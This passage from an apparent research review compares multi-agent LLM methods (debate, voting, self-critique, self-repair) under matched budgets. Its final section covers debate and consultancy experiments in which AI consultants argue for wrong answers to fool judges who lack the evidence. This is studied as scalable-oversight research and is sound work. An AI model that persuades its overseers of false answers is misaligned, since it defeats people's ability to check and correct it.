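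where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from. Put another way, the lone model could write the message itself and then do whatever its recipient would have done, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher.

The weakness of this argument is that "lowest possible" refers to an ideal reader, while real models overlook facts in long or cluttered text. A short message containing the right fact may be more useful to them than the whole text. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that multi-agent systems will catch up with a single model as it uses its context less well. The inequality also doesn't account for computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for debaters who all start with the same evidence, and notes that it doesn't show whether debating or voting makes better use of a given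 number of tokens.

Tran and Kiela either gave a single call the entire thinking budget or divided it among several agents. In their debate, two models answered independently and criticised each other, then another call chose the final answer. They tested four models on questions from MuSiQue and a similar set, FRAMES. With 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single call 29.0%, but with 500 they averaged 38.0% and 39.0% respectively. Tran and Kiela disregard the 100-token result because that is too few tokens for useful reasoning in either system. They report that, at every larger budget, the single call was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

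At 500 tokens, debate trailed the single call in six of the eight combinations of model and question set, but led in both that used Gemini 2.5 Pro (66.0% to 60.0% on FRAMES and 43.5% to 39.1% on MuSiQue). Budget matching was also least reliable for Gemini models. A single Gemini call showed much less reasoning than its requested thinking budget allowed, while several calls with the same total budget showed more. A prompt that encouraged longer thinking raised the single call's score to 42.3% on MuSiQue, close to debate's, but lowered it to 45.0% on FRAMES. The unequal reasoning may therefore explain debate's win on MuSiQue, but probably not its win on FRAMES.

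In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations on tasks that involve tools. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, they found that the benefit of a team shrinks as the single agent improves, and becomes a loss once the single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The audit took 18 comparisons from this work, all on software and command-line tasks. The team was ahead in five, and teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. The shared limit keeps either side from taking more steps than the limit allows, but steps can differ in length, so the two sides may still use unequal amounts of tokens and money.

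### One agent playing every part

In many multi-agent systems, the agents all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the sequence. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) therefore had one agent play every role in a single conversation. At each step, their program appends the next role's instructions to the conversation, and the model responds in that role. They prove that this produces the same transcripts, with the same probabilities, as separate agents would. The proof assumes that each role sees the whole conversation so far, that tools always return the same result for the same input, and that the model's output either has no randomness or uses shared randomness.

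The single conversation should also cost less to run, because the model can reuse its stored intermediate calculations (the KV cache) for text it has already processed. Separate agents have to process the shared text again. Xu and colleagues report that the single agent performed as well as the original multi-agent system at a lower cost on seven benchmarks, including coding, maths, question answering and travel planning.

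In this baseline, one model plays every role in a single conversation, which keeps the roles and the messages but removes the separate agents. If it ties with the multi-agent system, that is evidence that the agents don't need to be separate, but it doesn't show whether the criticism or argument between the roles was useful. Peer debate breaks one of the proof's assumptions, because debaters write their first answers without seeing anyone else's, while in a single conversation the second debater would read the first one's answer before starting. One model also can't reproduce a team of different models, although in a pilot test it matched one automatically designed workflow that combined two models.

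### Results in favour of multi-agent systems

Some of the best evidence that communication can beat voting at a similar cost comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with many different numbers of votes, debaters, drafts and rounds, and plotted accuracy against estimated computing time. These were the best scores at up to about twenty times the cost of a single answer:

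| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 copies, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate beat the vote by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. The vote stopped improving at about ten answers, so more answers would not have closed the gap. A smaller mixture, in which three calls write drafts and a fourth combines them, scored 70.1%, which was better than the vote of ten. It should also use fewer tokens than seven separate answers, even counting the drafts that the fourth call reads. By the directional rule, this result supports a gain on tokens as well as on time.

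The main doubt is whether the differences are real, because each score has a margin of error of about three points. All the methods answered the same questions, which probably makes the differences more certain than the separate scores, but Wunderlich and colleagues give no margin of error for them. They point to similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. Picking the best setting of each method also favours methods with more settings to try. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two numbers to vary, while voting has one. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, picking the best of twenty equally good systems on 100 questions overstated its advantage by 6.9 points on average. The effect shrinks with more questions, but on 1,000 it could still be about two points, which is more than debate's lead.

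*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2025) tested whether debate makes models' responses safer. Three models discussed requests for harmful help over three rounds, and another model, LlamaGuard, labelled each response safe or unsafe. The most successful form of debate added a fourth agent that questioned the others' reasoning. The baseline was self-critique guided by human-written rules. It produced about 35% fewer tokens per turn, so Asad and colleagues gave it extra revisions until both methods had generated about the same number of tokens. Debate still had the lower error rate. Qwen, one of the models, needed up to nine self-critique revisions to approach the result of a three-round debate.

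The debaters may have had help that self-critique lacked. In the stronger versions of the method, a separate model writes a lesson after each debate that produced an unsafe response, and the debaters can use these lessons later. Without this memory, the debate did worse than self-critique on HarmBench, a set of direct requests for harmful content:

| Share of unsafe responses on HarmBench | First trio of models | Second trio |
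|---|---|---|
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Debate with a questioner, no memory | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| The same debate with a searchable memory of lessons | 15.2% | 6.4% |

On these requests, debate's lead over self-critique seems to depend more on the memory than on the exchange of arguments. Giving self-critique the same lessons would test this. The evidence for debate is stronger on CoSafe, a set of indirect requests spread over a conversation. There, debate without any memory produced fewer unsafe responses than self-critique (4.5% against 8.1% for the first trio, and 5.8% against 11.2% for the second).

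Asad and colleagues also compared debate with independent sampling, but their baseline barely benefited from the extra samples. They averaged the error rate over three or five responses from each model, and this average stays about the same however many responses there are (it was 42.8% with three and 42.7% with five). Debate without memory had an error rate of 28.9%. When they counted a request as handled safely if at least one of the five responses was safe, the sampling error rate fell to 29.7%, almost the same as debate's. That figure assumes a perfect way to pick out the safe response. A fair baseline would have a model choose among the five, and its error rate would probably be between 29.7% and 42.7%.

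### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that they measure the budget differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate computing time, which depends on whether tokens are read or written, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer token by token. With their formulas, model and hardware, generating a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one. The small debate at the start of this section would then use about as much of the budget as 6.5 separate answers, compared with 9.6 when all tokens count equally. Reading other agents' work takes many tokens but little computing time, so a time budget is more favorable to debate than a token budget.

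Sampling error also explains some of the disagreement. Debate's lead of 1.3 points over voting in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment lies well inside the interval of −6.5 to +3.5 points that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found. The two debate results are compatible, and neither shows a difference from zero.

The results for mixture-of-agents conflict. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found it 7.2 points below the sampling curve, with an interval from −11.8 to −2.8, while Wunderlich and colleagues found it 2.7 points above a vote on the same benchmark. The choice of budget can't explain this, since even a vote of five answers scored about five points more than the mixture in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment. That experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and Wunderlich and colleagues mainly used a 70-billion one, but they also found mixtures among the most efficient methods with an 8-billion model. Scoring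 may account for some of the difference. Wunderlich and colleagues took whichever option the model rated most likely at the end, so every question got an answer, whereas about 5% of the mixture's calls in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment gave no readable answer. Such failures can lower a mixture's score more than a vote's, because a mixture depends on its last call and a vote can still count the other answers.

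The studies also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. If a model already gets most questions right, discussion can fix few mistakes and could turn many right answers wrong, which fits the pattern that Kim, Gu and colleagues report. Discussion is more likely to help on questions where voting no longer improves accuracy but the model sometimes finds the right answer. On the hardest MMLU-Pro questions, single answers were correct 8.4% of the time, while the methods that Wunderlich and colleagues tested averaged 17.4% at their highest budgets. On the easiest questions, accuracy rose only from 94.4% to 96.6%.

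Finally, some multi-agent systems have information or tools that the baseline lacks. Debaters who all start from the same question, without separate evidence of their own, can give each other more computation but no new evidence. In RedDebate, by contrast, the lessons came partly from an outside evaluator. Unequal tools can matter even more. One of the positive results in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, 96.5% against 57.0%, comes from a comparison in which the two sides had different tools.

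## Self-critique compared with simply trying again

A single model can also use extra calls to critique and revise its own answer, sometimes for several rounds. Self-repair is the equivalent for programs. The model writes a program and a computer runs it on a set of tests. If a test fails, the model gets its program back with the error message, explains the fault and writes a corrected version.

Researchers have usually compared self-critique methods with a single answer, even though revision gives the model extra attempts. When the baseline gets fresh attempts too, small models mostly gain nothing from critiquing their own work and often do worse. There is less evidence for large models and for feedback from compilers and databases, because few experiments include that baseline.

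### What another attempt is worth

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a programming task, and the tests can recognise a correct program. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, at least one of two attempts succeeds 51% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 83% of the time. The later attempts use no information about the earlier ones. Because the tests show which attempts succeed, repeated attempts can solve tasks where a majority vote would fail.

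Real gains are smaller because some tasks are too hard for the model. If it solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the others, its average success rate is still 30%, but five attempts raise that to only 49.5%.

Without tests, the revised answer replaces the first one whether or not it is better. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, b the share of right answers that revision spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The accuracy after revision is

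a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

If a model's initial accuracy is a, and revision makes a fraction b of its right answers wrong and corrects a fraction c of its wrong ones, accuracy rises only if (1 − a)c is greater than ab. A model that starts at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so revision must correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong.

### Stopping when the answer is right

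In some early experiments on self-correction, the model stopped revising once its answer matched the answer key. It therefore never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so revision could not lower its score. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised, no key |
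|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Guessing on the retries would bring the score close to 89.7%. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. A guesser who knew only that those answers were wrong, and never repeated an option, would get a quarter of those questions right on the first retry and the same number on the second. That would raise the score to 87.9%, so the answer key could account for nearly all of the gain.

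Without an answer key, the losses from self-critique depend on the model and the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, lost between 0.5 and 3 points after two rounds of self-critique, tested with three different prompts on 200 questions from each set. Losses that small could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign of a gain.

Huang and colleagues also found a baseline with a poor prompt. On a constrained writing task, Self-Refine's published prompts scored 53.0 with a single answer and 61.1 after self-correction, which took seven calls. The critique prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. When the researchers put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

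### Four ways to retry a failed program

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave self-repair both a fresh-attempt baseline and a placebo. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open-weight model for programming, and the 378 tasks each asked for a short Python function. The model wrote one program per task. If that program failed, the model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

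- a fresh attempt, with the original prompt and nothing else
- the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, with no details
- the failed program and the real test output, which gave the failing input, the expected result and the actual result
- the failed program, the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting

Comparing fresh attempts with no retry measures the value of more attempts. Comparing the empty notice with fresh attempts isolates the effect of showing the model its own failed program. Replacing the notice with real test output isolates the effect of the diagnostic information, and the last condition adds written reflection.

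| Share of tasks solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and empty notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test output and reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, repair with test output beat no retry by 12.2 points. It also scored 6.1 points below fresh attempts, a difference of about 23 tasks. The gain over no retry splits into three parts:

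more attempts (+18.3) + seeing the failed program (−6.1) + test output (0.0) = +12.2

The extra attempts more than account for the 12.2-point gain in this experiment. With only the no-retry baseline, the entire gain would have appeared to come from the feedback.

The four conditions allowed the same number of retries but used different numbers of tokens. At the smallest size, fresh attempts generated 63,000 tokens in total, repair with test output 129,000, and reflection 345,000. Matching the tokens would therefore only have helped the fresh attempts.

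In all four conditions, including fresh attempts, the loop stopped as soon as a program passed the tests used for scoring, so the tests worked much like the answer key in the earlier experiments. The comparison between conditions is still fair because all of them had this advantage, but a programmer without a complete set of tests should expect lower scores from any of them. The test output also quoted inputs from the scoring tests, which, if anything, should have favoured repair.

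### Anchoring on a failed attempt

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that can see its failed program makes small edits to it instead of looking for another approach. In the conditions that included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. This suggests anchoring, but similarity alone doesn't prove harm, because the right correction is sometimes a single character.

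Another possible explanation is that small models do badly with any long prompt because the extra text distracts them. Verma tested this by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant effect, with any change bounded at about 3.5 points in either direction. This makes distraction less likely to be the main cause. However, the scores without examples match the single-answer scores, so the test seems to have measured only first attempts, and a small effect on each attempt could add up over eight retries.

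*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points to the same conclusion with a different kind of task. It examined small models that call software tools and tended to repeat a call that had just failed. Replacing that call in the prompt with a different failed call removed most of the tendency. The repetition seems to depend more on that particular call being in the prompt than on the prompt showing a failure.

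The penalty shrinks with better models. At 7 billion parameters, the empty notice lowered the score by about two points, and reflection finished 0.8 points, or three tasks, ahead of fresh attempts while generating 2.5 times as many tokens. Neither difference was statistically significant. Verma found that the larger model was anchored about as strongly as the smaller ones, and suggests that anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is closer to correct. The penalty also shrank in a second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder, from 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 points at 6.7 billion.

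Some of this narrowing occurs because the models had different numbers of failed tasks to retry. The smallest DeepSeek model failed about 80% of the tasks at first, while the largest Qwen model failed 29%, so the DeepSeek model had far more chances to incur a penalty. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks that first failed gives 14% to 18% for the models of up to 3 billion parameters, 11% for the larger DeepSeek and 7% for the largest Qwen. The adjusted penalty still declines, but less steeply than the raw one.

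### When the content of the feedback matters

Feedback may still have some useful content. At 3 billion parameters, real test output led to a score 2.6 points higher than the empty notice did. This difference of ten tasks is too small to distinguish from chance, but the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small code models, found that generic diagnostic bullet points were no substitute for evidence from running the program. The two studies disagree about whether diagnostic content beats a placebo. Verma's fresh-attempt baseline serves a separate purpose, to show whether repair is worth doing at all.

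Olausson, Inala and colleagues had compared repair with fresh attempts before either study, in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). They gave the baseline as many fresh programs as there were first programs and repairs combined. With GPT-4 on a set of harder programming problems, ten first programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh programs, while two first programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 fresh ones. Repair worked better when the model spread its attempts over many first programs, as one would expect if a bad first program is hard to fix. They didn't count the tokens used for feedback in their main comparison, but they report similar trends when those tokens were included.

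"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" also compared GPT-4's feedback on its own failing programs with feedback from people. Sixteen people wrote 80 comments on 40 of these programs, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs for each comment. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's own comments and 52.6% of the time with the human comments. Because the number of attempts was the same, this is good evidence that the content of a critique can matter. The obvious difference was accuracy, since 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments were plainly wrong, compared with seven of the human ones.

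*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) found a similar pattern with models as teachers. After ten attempts, a model's own feedback changed its accuracy by −1.2 to +8.7 points, depending on the task, compared with refining an answer without guidance. Feedback from the best available teacher added 9.2 to 16.6 points. Choosing the best teacher for each student probably inflates those figures somewhat, but the difference is large. In both experiments, the better feedback brought in knowledge that the model lacked or had failed to use, so the results support outside help more than self-critique.

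### Counting answers or choosing among them

The programming experiments used tests to identify a correct answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths questions, with no such help during the attempt. It used 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

The seven methods were a single chain of thought, planning before solving, Self-Refine with three rounds of critique, two versions of Reflexion, Best-of-N and peer debate. In the first version of Reflexion, the model judges its own answer and, if it judges the answer wrong, writes a reflection and tries again. The second version always retries. In Best-of-N, the model writes eight answers and picks one as the best. The largest model was tested with only four of the seven methods.

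Mirzaei compared each method's accuracy with that of a vote over repeated samples, matched for the number of tokens generated. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably more accurate than the vote, and in ten the method was reliably less accurate. All ten involved a model inspecting its own output. Only two of the ten remain significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, but Self-Refine, the forced version of Reflexion and Best-of-N scored below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons.

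Whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. In all four settings where it ran, it beat a single chain of thought by 2.0 to 3.4 points but finished 2.3 to 5.6 points below the curve. Self-Refine never beat even a single chain of thought, scoring exactly the same in five of the six settings and lower in the sixth. Its critiques seem to have done little damage, but the model would have gained 3.6 to 6.3 points by spending those tokens on more answers and a vote.

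The cleanest test of self-inspection uses Best-of-N. Mirzaei took the eight answers the model had chosen from and used the most frequent one as the final answer instead. The questions, model and answers were the same, so only the final selection could make a difference.

| Model and questions | Model chooses | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
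| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting votes beat the model's own choice in every row, although the differences at 7 billion parameters were small enough to be chance. Part of the problem was position bias, as the smallest model picked the first answer in the list about three-quarters of the time. The gap narrowed at 7 billion mainly because the model's choice usually agreed with the vote. On GSM8K, the choice and the vote disagreed on 30 of 150 questions at the smallest size and on only eight at the largest. At every size, when they disagreed and one was right, it was more often the vote.

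The result at 7 billion parameters, the largest size, is still uncertain. About one in ten MATH-500 responses from the single-answer methods hit a length limit and counted as wrong, while a vote could use the answers that finished. On the 109 questions that every method finished at that size, Best-of-N scored 2.7 points above the sampling curve. But those were the shorter and easier questions, so neither analysis is clearly right.

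With Reflexion, the smallest model rated its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never reflected or retried. The method therefore used little compute, and on GSM8K it scored 74.0%, 3.9 points above the curve at that level of compute. It also beat plain chain of thought by two points, which can't have been due to reflection. The version that always retried used more compute and scored 71.3%, five points below the curve at that higher level. Anyone testing a method that acts only in some cases should report how often it acts.

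Testing on maths also favours the vote. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where a critique has more to improve. These experiments don't show how it would compare with fresh drafts on that kind of task.

### Feedback from compilers and databases

The case for self-repair is stronger when a program provides the feedback, since a compiler can identify errors the model missed. Two projects report gains from this kind of repair, but neither compares it with a fair sampling baseline.

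In *CRUST-Bench*, Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate 100 software projects from C into safe Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. OpenAI's o1 passed the tests on 15 projects at the first attempt. It passed on 28 after three rounds of repair with compiler messages, and on 37 when the messages also included failing tests.

This compares one attempt with up to four. Four independent fresh attempts, each solving 15% of projects on average, would together solve between 15% of projects (if the same ones succeeded every time) and 47.8%. The repair result falls within that range, so it doesn't show whether o1 did better by repairing than it would have by starting again.

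A pilot test on ten projects also compared two ways of using six calls per project. One method wrote a single translation and repaired it up to five times, while the other wrote three translations and repaired each once. The single translation did better with both models tested. But since both methods used repair, the pilot shows how to divide calls between new translations and repairs, not whether repair beats fresh attempts. The methods also used different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), and ten projects is a very small sample.

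In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026) tested repair on 2,471 questions that models had to turn into database queries. Their system retries when a query causes an error or returns nothing. They scored each query from 0 to 1 by how closely its results matched the reference results. They ran the sampling baseline with two models.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
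|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Best of three samples | 0.373 | 0.467 |
| Repair with database feedback | 0.438 | 0.542 |

Repair easily beat sampling, but so did a single query, which suggests that the sampling baseline was flawed. The single query used a temperature of zero, while the samples used 0.7. The selection rule accepted the first sample that returned any result, even a wrong one. It tried an average of only 1.37 samples with GPT-4o-mini and 1.16 with GPT-4o, so for most questions the "best of three" was just one query generated at the higher temperature. A fairer baseline would keep the original query and try again only when the database reported a failure.

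Prokopiou and colleagues acknowledge both the temperature problem and the lack of a retry without feedback. They compared two kinds of feedback on the queries that their system chose to correct. Raw error messages from the database gave 19.9% exact matches, and hints that a model wrote after checking the database's structure gave 20.9%. The hints therefore added little, but error messages are also feedback, so the comparison can't show how much a retry without feedback would help.

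*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It compared up to five repair attempts with five independent samples on short Python problems, using four models from 2024 and 2025. Repair did at least as well as sampling for all but the smallest model (8 billion parameters), and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The methods again used different temperatures, zero for repair and 0.8 for sampling. Some of the token savings may also come from stopping at the first success, which sampling can also do.

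Repair should do better than a fresh attempt on long programs. If a program has ten parts and the model gets each right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a fresh attempt gets the whole program right only 10.7% of the time. If the first attempt has two faulty parts and the error messages identify them, the model can keep the other eight, and rewriting the two succeeds 64% of the time. The C projects averaged 958 lines, while Verma's tasks were single short functions, where starting again discards very little.

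A search found no budget-matched tests of self-repair on 2026 frontier models, although some may exist. The narrower gap between self-repair and trying again at 7 billion parameters suggests that a stronger model would do only slightly worse by looking at its failed attempt than by starting over, at least on easy tasks. But people give frontier models harder tasks, and a first attempt at a hard task may be as poor a starting point as a small model's attempt at a short function.

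## Debate before a judge who cannot see the evidence

Debate can help a judge by supplying missing information, much as compilers and human reviewers can improve a model's second attempt, because the judge usually starts out knowing less than the debaters. In the most common experiment, the debaters have read a story and the judge hasn't. The judge then sees passages from the story, a case for each answer, and each side's replies to the other. Judges who see a debate easily outperform unaided judges, who get none of this material. When the baseline judge also gets passages or a case for each answer, most of the advantage disappears, and there is little sign so far that the replies matter.

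### The hidden-text design

The questions come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has four options, but experimenters keep only the correct one and a wrong one that earlier readers found tempting, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Later experiments use only the hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and nearly everyone got right with unlimited time.

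Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the hidden-text version in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two debaters read the whole story, and each defends one answer. The judge sees the question, the two answers, the arguments, and any quotations the debaters reveal. The software marks genuine quotations, so a debater can misinterpret a passage but can't pass off an invented one as real. Debaters can write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so one round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story.

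The debaters' access to the story stands in for expertise. The judge, who can't read it, knows less than they do, but the experimenters still know the right answer. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge rarely helps the judge. However, this design covers only a gap in information, and a judge who lacks the debaters' reasoning ability might have different problems.

### Early experiments in which arguments added nothing

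The first tests on QuALITY had a baseline that many later ones lack. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges see the story, but only for 90 seconds. Experienced writers wrote a short argument for each answer and chose up to three excerpts to support it. The 194 judges worked under three conditions: the story alone, the story with the excerpts, and the story with the excerpts and arguments.

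Judges did best with the excerpts and no arguments, and worst with the story alone. In roughly half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. Accuracy on those questions was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. Debate would have appeared to help by 3.7 points if the story alone had been the only baseline, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower with debate than with the same excerpts and no arguments.

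Neither writer in this experiment could respond to the other, which may have removed the most useful part of a debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new judges, kept the better-performing half after a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The baseline again included the excerpts, and judges could abstain.

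| Share of correct judgments | Excerpts only | Excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| After the opening arguments | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| After the counter-arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |

Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a significant effect. The result was the same under a scoring rule that encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

These judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, so the arguments may have had little to add. The baseline was also stronger than it looks, because the people arguing for each answer had chosen the excerpts, and a judge who saw only excerpts still benefited from that work. The two experiments are good evidence that the written arguments added nothing to well-chosen excerpts in short, fixed exchanges. They don't show whether two opposing experts could help a judge who has no access to the story.

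### Consultancy and the skill of the liar

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge, who could ask questions and decide when to stop. They compared debate with consultancy, which they introduced for this purpose. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so a round has the same maximum length in both conditions.

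The idea comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training rewards answers that merely sound true. Consultancy is meant as a worst case of this, with a single expert who tries to be believed whether or not the answer is right. Assigning the wrong answer half the time also makes the comparison with debate fair, since neither condition gives the judge a clue about which answer is more likely. A real model might be right much more often than that, so the baseline is harsher than simply asking a model for its answer. (A later variant, open consultancy, lets the model choose which answer to defend.)

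The human debaters were mostly members of New York University's debate team, and the AI debater was GPT-4. All the judges were people.

| Judge accuracy | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 as the expert | 78% | 80% |

The ten-point lead for human debate was statistically significant (p = 0.04), while the small deficit for AI debate was not. The conditions weren't fully controlled, because debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. The researchers report checks that partly correct for this.

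The lead of human debates over human consultancies may come from the choice of evidence. The amount of evidence can't explain it, because consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, against 3.5%). In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to reveal that evidence.

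With GPT-4 as the expert, consultancy looked strong because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Let h be the share of honest consultants the judge believes, and d the share of dishonest ones. Since the two kinds are equally common,

accuracy = ½h + ½(1 − d)

Judges believed GPT-4 74% of the time when it was honest and 13% of the time when it was dishonest, so their accuracy was about 80%. With human consultants, their accuracy was 74%. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time, so they must have believed honest ones about 88% of the time. Judges were less accurate with human consultants because people were more convincing than GPT-4 in both roles, but by a larger margin when lying.

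Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie lets the judge be sure the consultant is wrong, while some doubt always remains about an honest consultant. A consultant that confessed whenever it was arguing for the wrong answer would give the judge a perfect score, but that baseline would be unreliable if the consultant lied better. However, dishonest debaters can be clumsy too, and GPT-4 was a poor debater in other ways. About 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people. AI debate and AI consultancy could therefore have tied partly because GPT-4 debated poorly, and not only because it lied poorly.

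### From an unaided judge to one with the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) added a lower and an upper reference point in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote sixteen versions, and a second copy that did not have the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies ran for three rounds and were limited to 900 words in total.

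| Condition | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Judge has the story | 89% | 92.5% |

Two of the human figures need some care. Khan and colleagues took the 89% for people who had the story from the creators of QuALITY, and didn't test such people themselves. They also tested the unaided judges on a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice.

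The AI judge scored 48% unaided, which is about what guessing would produce. The stories are in the public domain and may have been in the model's training data, so a judge that remembered them could answer without the debate. The low score makes it unlikely that the judge remembered them. People scored ten points above chance, perhaps because some right answers sound more plausible, or because those 24 questions happened to be easier.

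However, the unaided baseline can't show that argument caused the gain, because a debate adds quotations, arguments and an opponent all at once. Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments by running debates with quotations only, arguments only, or both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy, apparently because they helped the side with the wrong answer more than the side with the right one. The main experiment used both because people find that more natural to read. Of the sixteen human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

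Parrish and colleagues had found the same order with human judges two years earlier. But quotations are still part of the contest when two opponents choose them. Experimenters could test whether the contest itself helps by giving the judge the same number of quoted words, picked by a neutral model or a search program. None of the experiments in this section had that baseline.

The AI judge's score of 54% with consultancy shows that the same baseline can also be too weak. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. By the formula above, a judge that believes 90% of consultants and is right 54% of the time must believe about 94% of the honest ones and 86% of the dishonest ones. A judge that believed everyone would score 50%. Debate's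 22-point lead over consultancy comes partly from the AI judge's tendency to agree, which can't mislead it in the same way in a debate because the two sides disagree.

### The share of the gap recovered

With both reference points, one can ask how far a method takes the judge from no help to full access:

share of the gap recovered = (protocol − unaided) / (full access − unaided)

Here "protocol" means the judge's accuracy with the method being tested. For the AI judge, using the unrounded debate score of 75.6%, debate recovered

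(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 = 62%

and consultancy recovered 6 / 44.5 = 13%. For human judges, debate recovered 28 / 29 = 97% and consultancy 18 / 29 = 62%.

The measure makes judges with different starting points easier to compare, but small errors in the reference points can change it a lot. Khan and colleagues selected questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so they expect people with the story to score above 89%. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% for questions selected in a similar way. With that ceiling, debate's share for human judges falls from 97% to 86%, and with a ceiling of 100% it would be 70%.

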